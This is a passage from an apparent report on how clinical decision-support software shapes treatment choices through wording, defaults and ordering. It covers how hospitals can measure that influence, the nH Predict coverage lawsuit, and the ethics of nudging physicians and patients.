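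Responding to the wording isn't necessarily irrational. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer rejects the idea that people must always treat logically equivalent statements alike. A patient whose surgeon tells her that 90 of 100 people survive an operation may reasonably take this as a hint that he favours it. The hint is useful if the surgeon chose his words with her in mind, but misleading if he is reading from a template whose writer gave the wording no thought.

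### Wording combined with a default

Patients often encounter a particular wording and a default together, and the effects of the two don't simply add up. In *Framing the Default*, Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) asked 1,072 Americans to decide between two medications with different advantages and drawbacks. Some were asked which one they would choose, and others which one they would reject. For some participants, one medication was also the existing, preselected option. The choose-or-reject wording strongly affected decisions, but the default had no effect. In a similar question about two jobs, the default had a small effect.

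This study tested the wording of the question, not the description of outcomes as survival or mortality. It is still relevant to patient forms, since asking a patient which treatment she would rather avoid might produce a different answer from asking which one she wants. The absence of a default effect is less relevant to a consultation, because the participants had no physician who appeared to endorse the preselected drug, and changing it took no effort.

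*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports another American experiment, in which the default did come from a physician. Participants chose between a human doctor and an AI clinic for a diagnosis, and 47.1% chose the AI clinic. The odds of choosing it were 1.25 times as high when the physician said that he recommended the clinic to all his patients and that the nurse had already confirmed available appointments. Since about half of participants chose each option, this is a difference of roughly five or six percentage points.

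### Formats that reduce the influence

The simplest remedy for framing effects is to state both how many people a treatment helps and how many it does not. The Patient Information Forum, a British organisation, recommends sentences such as "treatment will be successful for 97 out of 100 patients and unsuccessful for 3". In a well-known problem that Giuliani and colleagues describe, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme is certain to save 200 while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. About 72% of participants chose the certain programme when the text said that 200 people would be saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the text said that 400 would die. DeKay (2024) notes on a conference poster that adding "and 400 people will not be saved" to the first version often eliminates the effect.

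Giving both the survival and death figures doesn't necessarily produce a result midway between those of the two wordings alone. Among Peng's student advisers, the average response to both was closer to the average for the survival wording, and the 1989 cancer study found the same. Many patients also prefer positive wording, as did 25 of 26 participants in one small study that van de Water and colleagues reviewed. This may be why balanced wording is rare. Only six of 182 official European documents on cancer screening fully used both wordings, according to *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe*.

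Presenting risk reductions in absolute numbers prevents another common distortion. A drug that lowers the risk of death from 15% to 12% saves three patients in 100, but the same effect can be described as a 20% reduction in risk. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making for prostate specific antigen* cites an experiment in which patients chose between two equally effective drugs. 57% chose the drug described in relative terms, and 15% chose the one described in absolute terms.

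*Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, also recommends using the same time frame and denominator for all options. Patients can compare "1 in 100" with "2 in 100" more easily than "1 in 100" with "1 in 50". The text should also state which group a figure applies to. A patient who hears that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems may think she will have problems in 30–50% of her own sexual encounters, when the figure refers to the share of patients affected.

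*Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compared these recommendations with 1,119 findings from 316 papers. It found strong support for using consistent denominators and for avoiding relative risks, "1 in X" figures and words such as "rare". Evidence was weaker for labels that tell patients whether a number is good or bad. Zikmund-Fisher also helped write the recommendations, so the comparison isn't entirely independent.

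For the woman with diabetes, suppose that the injection prevents slightly more heart attacks and strokes than the tablet but causes more nausea. With invented figures, a text that favours the injection could read: "The injection cuts the risk of a heart attack or stroke by a third, and 88% of patients have no need to stop it because of nausea." A text that favours the tablet could read: "Over the next year, 98 of 100 patients on the tablet have no heart attack or stroke, compared with 99 on the injection. Over five years, 12 of 100 stop the injection because of nausea." Both are accurate. The second makes the benefit look small by counting it over one year while counting the harm over five. A fairer version uses one period throughout:

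| Of 100 people like her, over five years | Tablet | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or stroke | 9 have one, 91 don't | 6 have one, 94 don't |
| Nausea | 2 stop the drug because of it, 98 don't | 12 stop the drug because of it, 88 don't |

Below the table, the software can subtract the figures for her and show that, with the injection, three fewer people have a heart attack or stroke and ten more stop treatment because of nausea. This still isn't neutral, because someone chose to show results over five years instead of one or ten, and left out weight loss, which may interest her most.

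Van de Water and colleagues found that people understand graphs better when they contain less information, so adding every outcome would make the proposal harder to understand. A picture of 100 figures with nine coloured in is a good compromise because it shows both how many people are affected and how many are not. It should include the other 91 figures because Ancker and colleagues report that showing only the affected people changes how likely the event seems.

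### When patients read the software's advice themselves

Some patients see the proposal in an online record or ask a chatbot directly. The physician then cannot notice a missing option or correct the wording before the patient reads it, and may not know what the patient has read.

In surveys, patients say they would be cautious about AI recommendations. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* surveyed about 110 men under surveillance for prostate cancer on how they would react if an AI recommended treatment or further surveillance. None would fully accept a recommendation for treatment, and only 2.8% would fully accept one for surveillance. Most would consider the advice and then consult a physician or do their own research. Because these men were already under surveillance, they may have been less open to treatment than newly diagnosed patients.

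Patients also say they would side with the physician in a disagreement. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, 146 of the 154 patients who took a side on a treatment decision chose the physician's view. But about a third of the survey's 229 participants were undecided or didn't answer.

An experiment suggests that a disagreement between an AI system and a clinician affects people more than they expect. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that a lung scan had found a small nodule, and to choose between another scan in six months and a more detailed scan immediately.

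| Advice | Participants who followed the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone advises waiting | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI both advise waiting | 63.3% |
| Radiologist advises the immediate scan, AI advises waiting | 64.5% |
| Radiologist advises waiting, AI advises the immediate scan | 47.9% |

The AI's advice influenced participants only when it recommended more testing than the radiologist did. The share who wanted the immediate scan against the radiologist's advice then rose from 37% to 52%, and participants rated the radiologist as a worse provider. The participants weren't real patients and the choice concerned a test, but fear of missing something could affect treatment decisions in the same way.

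If it does, giving patients direct access to AI advice will tend to increase the amount of care they receive. Language models already propose far more tests and prescriptions than physicians do. A physician who considers one of these unnecessary will have to explain why, and may order it anyway to avoid an argument. Outspoken patients would probably be affected most, whether the extra care helps or harms them. A hospital that lets patients see proposals should therefore ask physicians to add their reasons whenever they recommend less than the software does.

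### Tools that follow the patient's values

Choice architecture can also steer a patient towards what she herself wants. Bansback, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, built a decision aid that does this. The patient first divides 100 points among treatment features such as benefits, side effects and cost. She then reads about each feature, starting with the one she gave the most points, and rates how each treatment performs on it. Finally, she sees a summary in which the features that matter most to her have the widest rows and the best-matching treatment is already selected, though she can change the selection.

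The program finds that treatment by multiplying each treatment's score on a feature by the feature's weight and adding up the results. Suppose the woman with diabetes gives 40 points to avoiding needles, 30 to protecting her heart, 20 to losing weight and 10 to cost. The treatment scores are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Weight | Tablet | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding needles | 40% | 100 | 20 |
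| Protecting the heart | 30% | 60 | 80 |
| Losing weight | 20% | 20 | 90 |
| Low cost | 10% | 100 | 20 |
| Total | | 72 | 52 |

The tool would preselect the tablet. If she moved 30 points from avoiding needles to weight loss, the tablet's score would fall to 48 and the injection's would rise to 73. Two patients with identical medical records can therefore get different defaults, which isn't possible with a fixed rule.

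Only 20 healthy volunteers tested the tool, each with an imaginary illness. They spent 21% more time looking at the feature they considered most important than with a conventional decision aid, and seven changed their preferred treatment. (The paper gives this as 25%, but seven of 20 is 35%.) Everyone used the conventional version first, so some might have changed their minds on a second look anyway. The test also couldn't establish that the new choices were better.

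Using this calculation covertly is more paternalistic than showing it to the patient. She can disagree with a calculation she sees, but if the software only makes some rows wider, she may not notice that her first answer is shaping everything she reads. Bansback and colleagues wanted to use the calculation "more covertly", partly because critics regard openly telling patients the best option as paternalistic. Yet her first answer may be unreliable, since they also note that people often have unstable preferences about unfamiliar treatments. The tool lets her go back and change the points, and it should also show her how the total would change.

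### Whether a ranking decides what matters

In 2019 the ethicist Rosalind McDougall raised the underlying objection in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, using Watson for Oncology as her example. Software needs some measure of success to rank treatments. Ranking them by survival makes a longer life the goal, although one patient may care more about staying independent and another about being able to have children. A physician could ask about such goals before recommending anything. When the software has already fixed the goal and doesn't display it, the conversation starts from a recommendation based on a goal that nobody discussed with the patient. McDougall saw a risk that this would bring back paternalism, with the computer in the physician's role.

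She proposed keeping such software but making it value-flexible, so that it would ask about the patient's goals and rank treatments accordingly. This could prompt a conversation about values that a busy physician might otherwise skip.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning and had overlooked machine learning's potential to tailor treatment to the individual. He also objected that she hadn't distinguished evidence-based advice from decision-making. Watson only advised, and the physician and patient could still choose something else.

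Di Nucci's distinction is correct, but a ranking by survival can still change many decisions. Advice leaves people free to choose, yet patients tend to accept what their physician presents as standard, and physicians are influenced by what the software lists first. His point about tailoring doesn't solve this problem either, because a ranking based on very accurate predictions of how long each patient will live with each treatment can still fail to reflect what she cares about most.

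Value-flexible software has its own problems. Somebody must write the questions about values, and their wording can steer the answers. The proposal may also barely change in response to the answers, as happened when researchers told language models what patients wanted. And a patient's preferences can't settle how a hospital divides scarce care. If the injection best fits her goals but the insurer won't pay for it, the software should still rank it first and state the insurer's limit separately, so that the limit doesn't look like a result of her own wishes.

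*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that patients should help interpret the software's output as well as supply their preferences. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, it describes them as "fellow workers". This argument is most convincing where the patient knows something that the software doesn't. In the invented diabetes practices, the software assumes that patients have no heart disease if the entry is missing. A new patient who learns this can say that she had a heart attack five years ago in another city. Value-flexible software that asked only about her goals would miss this factual mistake.

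However, this takes time and confidence. A general invitation to take part could mainly help patients who already speak up. Asking every patient a specific question, such as whether she has ever had heart disease, would be fairer.

### What to tell the patient

Before deciding, a patient needs to know that software proposed the therapy, which reasonable options it left out, and whether cost influenced the proposal. The law may require more or less disclosure.

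Telling the patient about the software is unlikely to damage her trust. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that they wouldn't think worse of a physician who used AI, and some would think better of one. However, people who volunteer to discuss AI may be unusually favourable towards it. Telling the patient only that "AI assisted with this decision" gives her nothing she can use.

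The omitted options, including changing nothing for now, are more useful to the patient. The physician doesn't have to list every drug on the market, but he should mention any option a reasonable patient might prefer, especially if the software left it out because of a rule or missing data.

Cost is the most awkward of the three, and the Dutch survey of bedside rationing found that many physicians stay silent about it. The patient should know who pays, because a drug that is expensive for her insurer may cost her nothing. If the physician doesn't know whether the software takes cost into account, he should say so, and the hospital should find out.

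All this can fit into a short explanation. For the woman with diabetes, it could be:

> "The software suggests adding a tablet. It suggests a weekly injection only for people with heart disease on record, partly because the injection costs your insurer much more. Have you ever had heart trouble? Your record only starts in March. The injection would also help you lose weight, but more people stop taking it because of nausea. We could also change nothing and test again in three months. What matters most to you?"

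The hospital can show this text beside the proposal on the physician's screen, so that the physician doesn't have to remember the rule. If patients read the proposal themselves, the same information should appear above the recommendation, because a patient who has already decided on the tablet may not read any further. None of the experiments described here tested whether patients choose differently when they learn about omitted options or costs. A hospital should therefore try the text with some of its own patients and ask them afterwards which options they had and why the software proposed the one it did.

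## Measuring the influence on decisions before and after introduction

Patients can report which options they heard about, but not which drug they would have received if the software had presented the options differently. To find that out, a hospital has to compare decisions made under different presentations, or with and without a proposal. It can do this in a simulation before introducing the software, and with real patients afterwards.

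### A simulation with local physicians

The hospital picks about 20 cases from its own records and removes the names. Clinicians who are not in the test mark the cases in which the software's proposal is wrong. The hospital then randomly divides its physicians into groups that see the same cases on different versions of the screen. For patients like the woman with diabetes, one group might see both drugs with the tablet ticked, another both drugs with neither ticked, and a third no proposal. If physicians choose the tablet in 54% of decisions with the tick and 44% without it, the tick has raised the tablet's share by ten percentage points.

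Because physicians are randomly assigned to a screen, a difference in their decisions that is too large to be due to chance must come from the screen. But the result applies only to these written cases, and physicians may behave differently at work.

The hospital can also ask some physicians for a decision before and after they see the proposal. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements with the software in which the physician then adopts its proposal. If physicians initially disagree in 200 decisions and adopt the proposal in 50 of them, the switch rate is 25%.

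Some physicians would have changed their minds anyway, so a control group should reconsider its answers without seeing any advice. The switch rate can also understate the software's influence, because the physicians have already committed to an answer before they see the proposal. The hospital should calculate the rate separately for right and wrong proposals, since a 25% rate that would be alarming for wrong proposals would be disappointing for right ones.

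For doses and other quantities, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a physician plans to start a patient on 10 units of insulin, the software proposes 20, and he settles on 14. The weight of the advice is then (14 − 10)/(20 − 10), or 0.4. It would be 0 if he had ignored the advice and 1 if he had adopted it completely. Kostopoulou's review, *Advice taking in medical decision making* (2026), reports that people consistently give their own judgement more weight than the advice, which corresponds to a value below 0.5.

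An average weight of 0.4 can mean that every physician moves 40% of the way to the proposed dose, or that 40% of physicians adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. If the software proposes a dangerous dose, the second situation is worse, because four in ten patients get all of it. The weight also becomes erratic when the physician's initial dose is close to the proposed one. A physician who starts at 19 units, reads a proposal of 20 and chooses 22 has a weight of 3. It is therefore better to report the whole distribution and leave out cases where the initial and proposed doses nearly agree.

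### How many decisions to collect

A small simulation can easily miss an influence that matters. The number of decisions needed in each group depends on the two shares the hospital wants to tell apart, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 44% and 54%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.2464 + 0.2484)/0.01, or about 388 decisions per group.

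This assumes that every decision is independent, but a physician who likes injections will choose them repeatedly. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per physician and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same physician. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the hospital needs about 757 decisions per group, or 38 physicians per group and 76 in all. The correlation is usually a guess, but it strongly affects the sample size. At 0.15, the hospital would need about 1,494 decisions per group.

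A hospital with fewer physicians can show each of them both screens, with the tick in a random half of the cases. Each physician's general liking for injections then affects both halves equally, and about 37 physicians are enough in total. But a physician who sees the tick in only some cases may guess the purpose of the study. A single hospital can rarely detect smaller effects, because detecting a difference of five points instead of ten takes roughly four times as many decisions.

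### What to record after introduction

Many hospitals can't study real decisions because they don't record what the software displayed. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such records, called MedLog. Each model run creates a record with nine fields: technical details (such as the time), the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and any feedback.

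None of these fields is specifically for choice architecture, so the hospital should add the displayed options, their order, the preselected option, the wording version, and the physician's choice. For the woman with diabetes, an invented entry might read: "Shown: tablet, injection. Preselected: tablet. Wording: version B. Chosen: injection. Reason: weight. Time on screen: 14 seconds." The log also has to cover patients for whom the software proposed nothing. In a Vietnamese pilot of MedLog, the system created a record only when the model's estimated probability of severe tetanus exceeded 50%, so those records can't be used to identify patients the model missed.

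The most instructive of the four pilots was in an intensive care unit in Bern, where a model warned of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the model's average risk estimate was 0.18 when the last lactate blood test was under two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A low estimate could therefore be due merely to the lack of a recent test. Staff at the bedside could not have seen this pattern, and tests before the launch had suggested only a minor effect.

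A large log can make results seem more certain than they are. The Bern log contained 223,840 records from only 212 patient admissions, and records from the same patient resemble one another. Noori and colleagues therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole patients instead of single records. None of the pilots involved a choice between therapies, so they show that hospitals can keep such a log, but not that it will reveal steering in prescribing.

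The order of events in a log doesn't establish a cause. In Bern, patients had a lactate test within four hours after 74% of the circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the physicians may have independently noticed the deterioration that triggered the alarms.

### Reading the override rate

The override rate is easy to calculate from a log and easy to misread, since good advice and habitual acceptance both keep it low. In this invented example, two wards each receive 1,000 proposals, 40 of them wrong:

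| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals overridden | 35 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Right proposals overridden | 15 of 960 | 45 of 960 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

To tell the wards apart, clinicians have to review the overrides and a random sample of the accepted proposals without knowing what the physician chose. In a sample of 200 accepted proposals, they would expect to find about seven wrong ones on Ward B and one on Ward A. This review works less well for the choice between the tablet and the injection, because the right answer depends on what the patient wants.

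Ward B also illustrates that overriding advice isn't proof of careful judgement. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics reports that people tend to reject algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Kostopoulou is more cautious because some studies find that people prefer an algorithm's advice.

A hospital can't judge the software's influence from the override rate unless it knows what physicians prescribed before. It can find out by running the software silently for a few weeks before the launch, recording its proposals without showing them to anyone. Suppose physicians prescribe the tablet to 85% of the patients for whom the silent software would propose it, and to 95% once the proposal is visible. The override rate is then 5%, but prescribing has risen by ten percentage points. If physicians had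 already prescribed the tablet to 95% before the launch, the override rate would still be 5%, but prescribing would not have changed. A new guideline or a price cut in the same month could also explain an increase, so the hospital should introduce the software in some departments later than in others and compare them.

Splitting overrides by patient group, physician and cost can reveal problems that the average hides, but each comparison has its own trap:

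- **Patient group:** With the cheap therapy preset, the log for the invented outspoken and quiet groups would show override rates of 48% and 24%, although equally many patients in each wanted the costly one. Someone who saw only the log might conclude that the quiet patients were more satisfied with the cheap therapy, so the hospital also has to ask a sample of them.
- **Physician:** If the average override rate is 5%, a physician with 40 proposals has a 13% chance of never overriding one, even if he reads them all carefully. A hospital with 100 such physicians should expect about 13 with a perfect record of agreement.
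- **Cost:** Physicians may override costly proposals more often than cheap ones because the cheap ones are better, or because switching to a costly drug requires a form. The hospital should count the steps in each direction before it interprets the difference.

Severity complicates all three comparisons. In the Vietnamese pilot, the clinician who received the alerts was more likely to ignore them for patients with the most severe tetanus. Noori and colleagues suggest this could be because of alert fatigue, uncertainty about what the alert meant, or everyone already knowing how ill these patients were. The clinician wasn't treating the patients, so the pattern may not hold for physicians who are.

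### Rotating the order or the default

Randomly varying which option is preselected can measure the influence of preselection, which the override rate alone cannot. Suppose a pharmacy committee considers two blood pressure tablets interchangeable in effect, side effects and price, and the software randomly preselects one of them. If physicians prescribe the first tablet to 80% of patients when it is preselected and to 35% when the other is, changing the preselection shifts 45% of prescriptions. Randomly rotating the order of the options, with none preselected, measures the influence of position in the same way.

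Randomly rotating the preselected option gives a hospital the most convincing evidence it can get from routine care, because chance alone decides which screen each patient's physician sees. But the measured effect probably overstates the influence of defaults on harder choices, where physicians have more reason to override the preselection. Rotation would be unacceptable for the tablet and the injection, because some patients would get the wrong preselection just to measure the effect.

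Changing the screen from patient to patient can also cause mistakes when physicians click by habit. Changing it by ward and month, in random order, is safer but requires more data because patients on the same ward have a lot in common. The Bern researchers are running such a trial, in which two parts of the intensive care unit alternate at random between periods with and without alerts. The log covers only patients from the periods with alerts. If the model also runs silently in the other periods, comparing lactate tests after visible and hidden alerts would show whether the alerts prompt these tests.

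### Comparing patients on either side of a cut-off

If software proposes a treatment only above a cut-off, a hospital can measure its influence without changing anything. In the invented example, the software proposes the €5,000 therapy only when the chance of response is above 27.3%. A patient with a 27% chance and one with a 28% chance are medically almost the same, but the software proposes the therapy only for the second.

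Suppose 24% of 200 patients whose chances are up to two percentage points below the cut-off get the therapy, compared with 61% of 200 patients up to two points above it. Physicians would treat patients with better chances somewhat more often even without the software. If that trend accounts for two points of the 37-point gap, the proposal caused the other 35.

This conclusion fails if something else changes at the same cut-off. An insurer that pays only above 27.3% would produce the same jump even if no physician read the screen. Physicians who know the cut-off may also adjust an uncertain entry to get a patient over it. Unusually many patients just above the cut-off, and few just below, would be a sign of this.

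Even a clear result applies only to patients near the cut-off, not to those with a 60% chance, whose physicians might have prescribed the therapy anyway. The health that patients below the cut-off lose is also much harder to detect. With the invented benefits and harms, the therapy is worth about 0.1 QALYs to a patient at the cut-off. Treating an extra 35 patients in every 100 would therefore gain the group an average of 0.035 QALYs per patient, or 13 days in full health, which is too little to detect in the records of 400 people.

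### nH Predict and the cost of disagreeing

All these measurements are harder to interpret if an employer discourages staff from departing from the software. Journalists and patients say this happened with nH Predict, an American tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The dispute is about insurance coverage, not a physician's choice of therapy. The treating physician could recommend a longer stay, but the insurer decided whether to keep paying for it.

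The tool belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that manages such stays for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies that nH Predict determines coverage. The company's care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only physicians can refuse it. According to the company, these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

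The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of whether a patient still needs the facility. Even if the company's account is correct, the tool could therefore influence coverage decisions, because an earlier review creates an earlier opportunity to end coverage. This could happen even if the physician who makes the decision never sees the estimate.

The news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set a goal for staff to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, adds that staff who missed the 2023 target risked discipline. For a 20-day projection, the goal left about five hours of leeway if it applied to each patient, and more room for exceptions if it applied to an average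 over many patients. Either way, agreement with the tool under such a target is poor evidence that its estimates were right.

Refusals are well documented, but the figures don't isolate the tool's effect. UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to a Senate investigation reported by Healthcare Dive. In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to the insurer with newer figures from government inspectors. According to these figures, when patients or their providers appealed refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities, UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of them. It refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers.

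These numbers are troubling, but the company says that it doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation, and that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023. The inspectors' data come from June 2024, so if the company is right, it was refusing a great deal of care without this tool. The earlier rise coincided with the tool's introduction, but also with naviHealth taking over the reviews and with other automation.

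The often-repeated "90% error rate" is a misleading allegation. As Potter explains, the plaintiffs derived it from the share of appealed refusals that the company reversed, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is about two appeals and fewer than two reversals per 1,000 refusals. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so nobody can infer the error rate for the other 998 refusals from these appeals.

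Patients and their families sued in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs argue that the company broke a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), members overpaid for their insurance because the tool replaced the review they had been promised.

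The March 9 *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose and design, and about how it evaluated and paid its coordinators, but not the source code or underlying data. The order expressly leaves open whether nH Predict decided coverage. On September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to amend its defence and asked both sides to propose later deadlines. The previous schedule, set in Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class-action status and set December 2027 as the expected date for the case to be ready for trial. As of late 2026, the central allegation remains unproven.

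The coordinators' records could provide better evidence than the refusal rates. If patients' needs determined when coverage ended, the end dates should scatter around the projections about as widely as before staff had a target. A new cluster at the projected day would suggest that the projection was influencing decisions. Researchers would have to account for the review dates, because coordinators partly based them on the tool.

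### Signs that call for review or withdrawal

A hospital should decide what would make it intervene before it introduces the software. Suitable signs include:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A patient suffers serious harm after a physician accepts a wrong proposal | Withdraw the proposal at once and look for similar patients |
| Physicians correct fewer than half of the clearly wrong defaults | Remove the preselection |
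| The gap between patient groups has widened since the launch | Check for missing data, and suspend any default that withholds care from the disadvantaged group |
| Overrides become rarer although the software and the patients haven't changed | Review a sample of accepted proposals for habitual acceptance |
| Managers reward agreement with the software or penalise overrides | End the target and disregard override rates from that period |
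| Most appeals or complaints succeed | Review a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged |
| Physicians do worse than before on test cases without the software | Have them decide some cases unaided, then compare their answers with the software's |
| The model, wording, price or guideline changes | Repeat the simulation |

The 50% limit is only an example, and a hospital should set a stricter one where mistakes are dangerous. Limits also produce false alarms. In Bern, a running measure of the difference in the model's accuracy between men and women reached 0.231 in February 2026, just above the warning limit of 0.225, and then fell. Noori and colleagues attribute the spike to small numbers of patients. The limit was also unreliable, because they had estimated normal variation from only two 18-day periods. A single warning of this kind justifies a closer look at the cases but not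 automatic withdrawal.

After withdrawing a proposal, the hospital should keep the software running silently and keep recording what physicians choose. If prescribing returns to its earlier level, the proposal was probably still influencing it. If nothing changes, physicians may have been choosing the treatment on its merits, or the proposal may have created a habit that persists without it.

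## Who may set the defaults and what they must disclose

Anyone with the authority to remove a bad default can usually set defaults too. In practice, that may be anyone with permission to edit the configuration. The law only partly settles the ethical question of whether they may use this power to steer physicians, because legislators wrote most of the relevant rules to address unsafe devices, bribery or insurers' refusals.

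### Whether steering physicians is legitimate

People who defend nudging argue that some presentation is unavoidable and that physicians can still choose something else.

The radiotherapy trial supports the claim that presentation is unavoidable. The cancer physicians had first wanted to display a price beside each scan, according to the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Nudges, Pushes, and the Ethical Challenge of Behavioral Architecture*. The researchers looked for the cause of the unnecessary scans and found an order template with no default, on which physicians quickly clicked "daily". Leaving out a default had not made the form neutral. But this doesn't justify every kind of steering. A hospital has to list either the tablet or the injection first, but it doesn't have to preselect either. Preselecting one needs its own justification, such as evidence that physicians make more mistakes without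 a default.

Patients often can't choose something other than the default, and even physicians' freedom to do so can be nominal. In a hypothetical test, 40 of 100 physicians prescribe the injection when nothing is preselected, and 25 do when the tablet is preselected. All 100 are free to choose the injection in both cases. Some of the 15 who no longer prescribe it may have taken the default as good advice and changed their minds, which is harmless if the advice was honest. Others may have wanted the injection but given up after going through three menus. The hospital can ask them why they switched.

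Critics object that nudges bypass a person's judgement. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that influencing people by means other than rational persuasion reduces their control over their own decisions, even if every option stays open. Whether this applies to a pre-ticked box depends on why physicians keep the tick. A physician who keeps it because she trusts the pharmacy committee and reads the tick as its advice has used her judgement about whom to believe, unlike one who keeps it because changing it takes ten clicks. A hospital can therefore keep the tick and still meet much of the objection by making the alternative just as quick to order and displaying who chose the default and why.

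A hospital may also forbid a drug, and many do restrict what physicians can order. Physicians notice a ban and can complain about it. A default can be objectionable even where a ban is allowed, because it may shift hundreds of prescriptions without anyone having to defend it.

The remaining objection is about hidden purposes. The radiotherapy default worked even though the department had announced and explained it, so defaults don't have to be secret to work. But secrecy might have achieved more. The philosopher Luc Bovens observed in 2009 that nudges tend to work best when people don't notice them, and the trial had no secret version for comparison.

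### Whether saving money is a worse reason

The usual defence of a nudge is that it helps people get what they themselves would want. In a clinic, the system nudges the physician, the patient lives with the result, and the payer may keep the savings. That defence covers a default referral that the physician would otherwise forget, as long as the patient wants it. It doesn't cover a default that saves the payer money, which has to be justified by what it does for other people.

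A financial motive alone doesn't make a default wrong. Patients lose nothing when software preselects a generic tablet with the same active ingredient, and some pay less at the pharmacy. The moral difference arises when the patient gives something up, like the hypothetical patient with a 20% chance of responding to the €5,000 therapy. To tell whether a default is clinical or a spending limit, whoever sets it can ask whether they would keep it if both treatments cost the same. A spending limit needs to be justified as one. The same question applies when a default brings in money, as when a hospital preselects a scan it earns money on.

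A hospital might keep a default that limits antibiotic use even if all antibiotics were free, and part of the benefit would still go to future patients. It is therefore worth asking separately who benefits from a default and who pays.

Patients are also taxpayers and policyholders, and someone who didn't know whether she would ever need the therapy might well accept a limit that produces twice as much health as it gives up. This may justify the limit, but even a hospital convinced that its limit is just should state it as a rule rather than enforce it through a default. A fair limit applies to everyone in the same position, and a default exempts patients who ask insistently or whose physicians like to override software.

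### The publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle couldn't be made public. John Rawls developed a similar condition for principles of justice. Thaler and Sunstein adopted it for nudges, arguing that an institution shouldn't use a nudge it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly.

To apply the test, the hospital writes the announcement. For a preselected tablet it might read: "We have ticked the tablet because the injection costs insurers much more. We expect ten more patients in every 100 to receive the tablet. Some of them would do better on the injection." The hospital then asks whether physicians and patients could reasonably accept this reason, and whether the default would still work once they had read the announcement.

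| Design | What the announcement would have to admit | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic drug preselected | It has the same active ingredient and costs less | Yes |
| Palliative care referral unless the physician cancels it | Physicians often don't think of it | Yes, if patients can decline |
| Tablet preselected to save money | Some patients would do better on the injection | Only as an open limit with a route of appeal |
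| Infection risk shown only as "high" or "low" | Physicians who knew the number would treat more often | Doubtful, since they would ask for the number |
| Pain alert planned with a drug company's marketing staff | The company expects to sell more opioids | No |

The test is too easy to pass as a thought experiment, because a company can always say it would be happy to explain itself. Even Practice Fusion's contract contained a reassuring statement about guidelines. The hospital should therefore actually publish the announcement. It should include results by patient group, because people may approve of a rule whose burdens fall on a small or unpopular group. A fair limit may also be unpopular simply because people dislike limits, so the standard is whether people could reasonably accept the reason for it, not whether they would vote for it.

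Bovens distinguished between disclosing that an institution uses a type of nudge and making each instance recognisable. A statement on the hospital's website that "our software uses defaults to support good care" does only the first. The physician also needs to see which box the hospital ticked in advance, and the patient needs to hear about it if it affects her.

### How the number of options became a legal question

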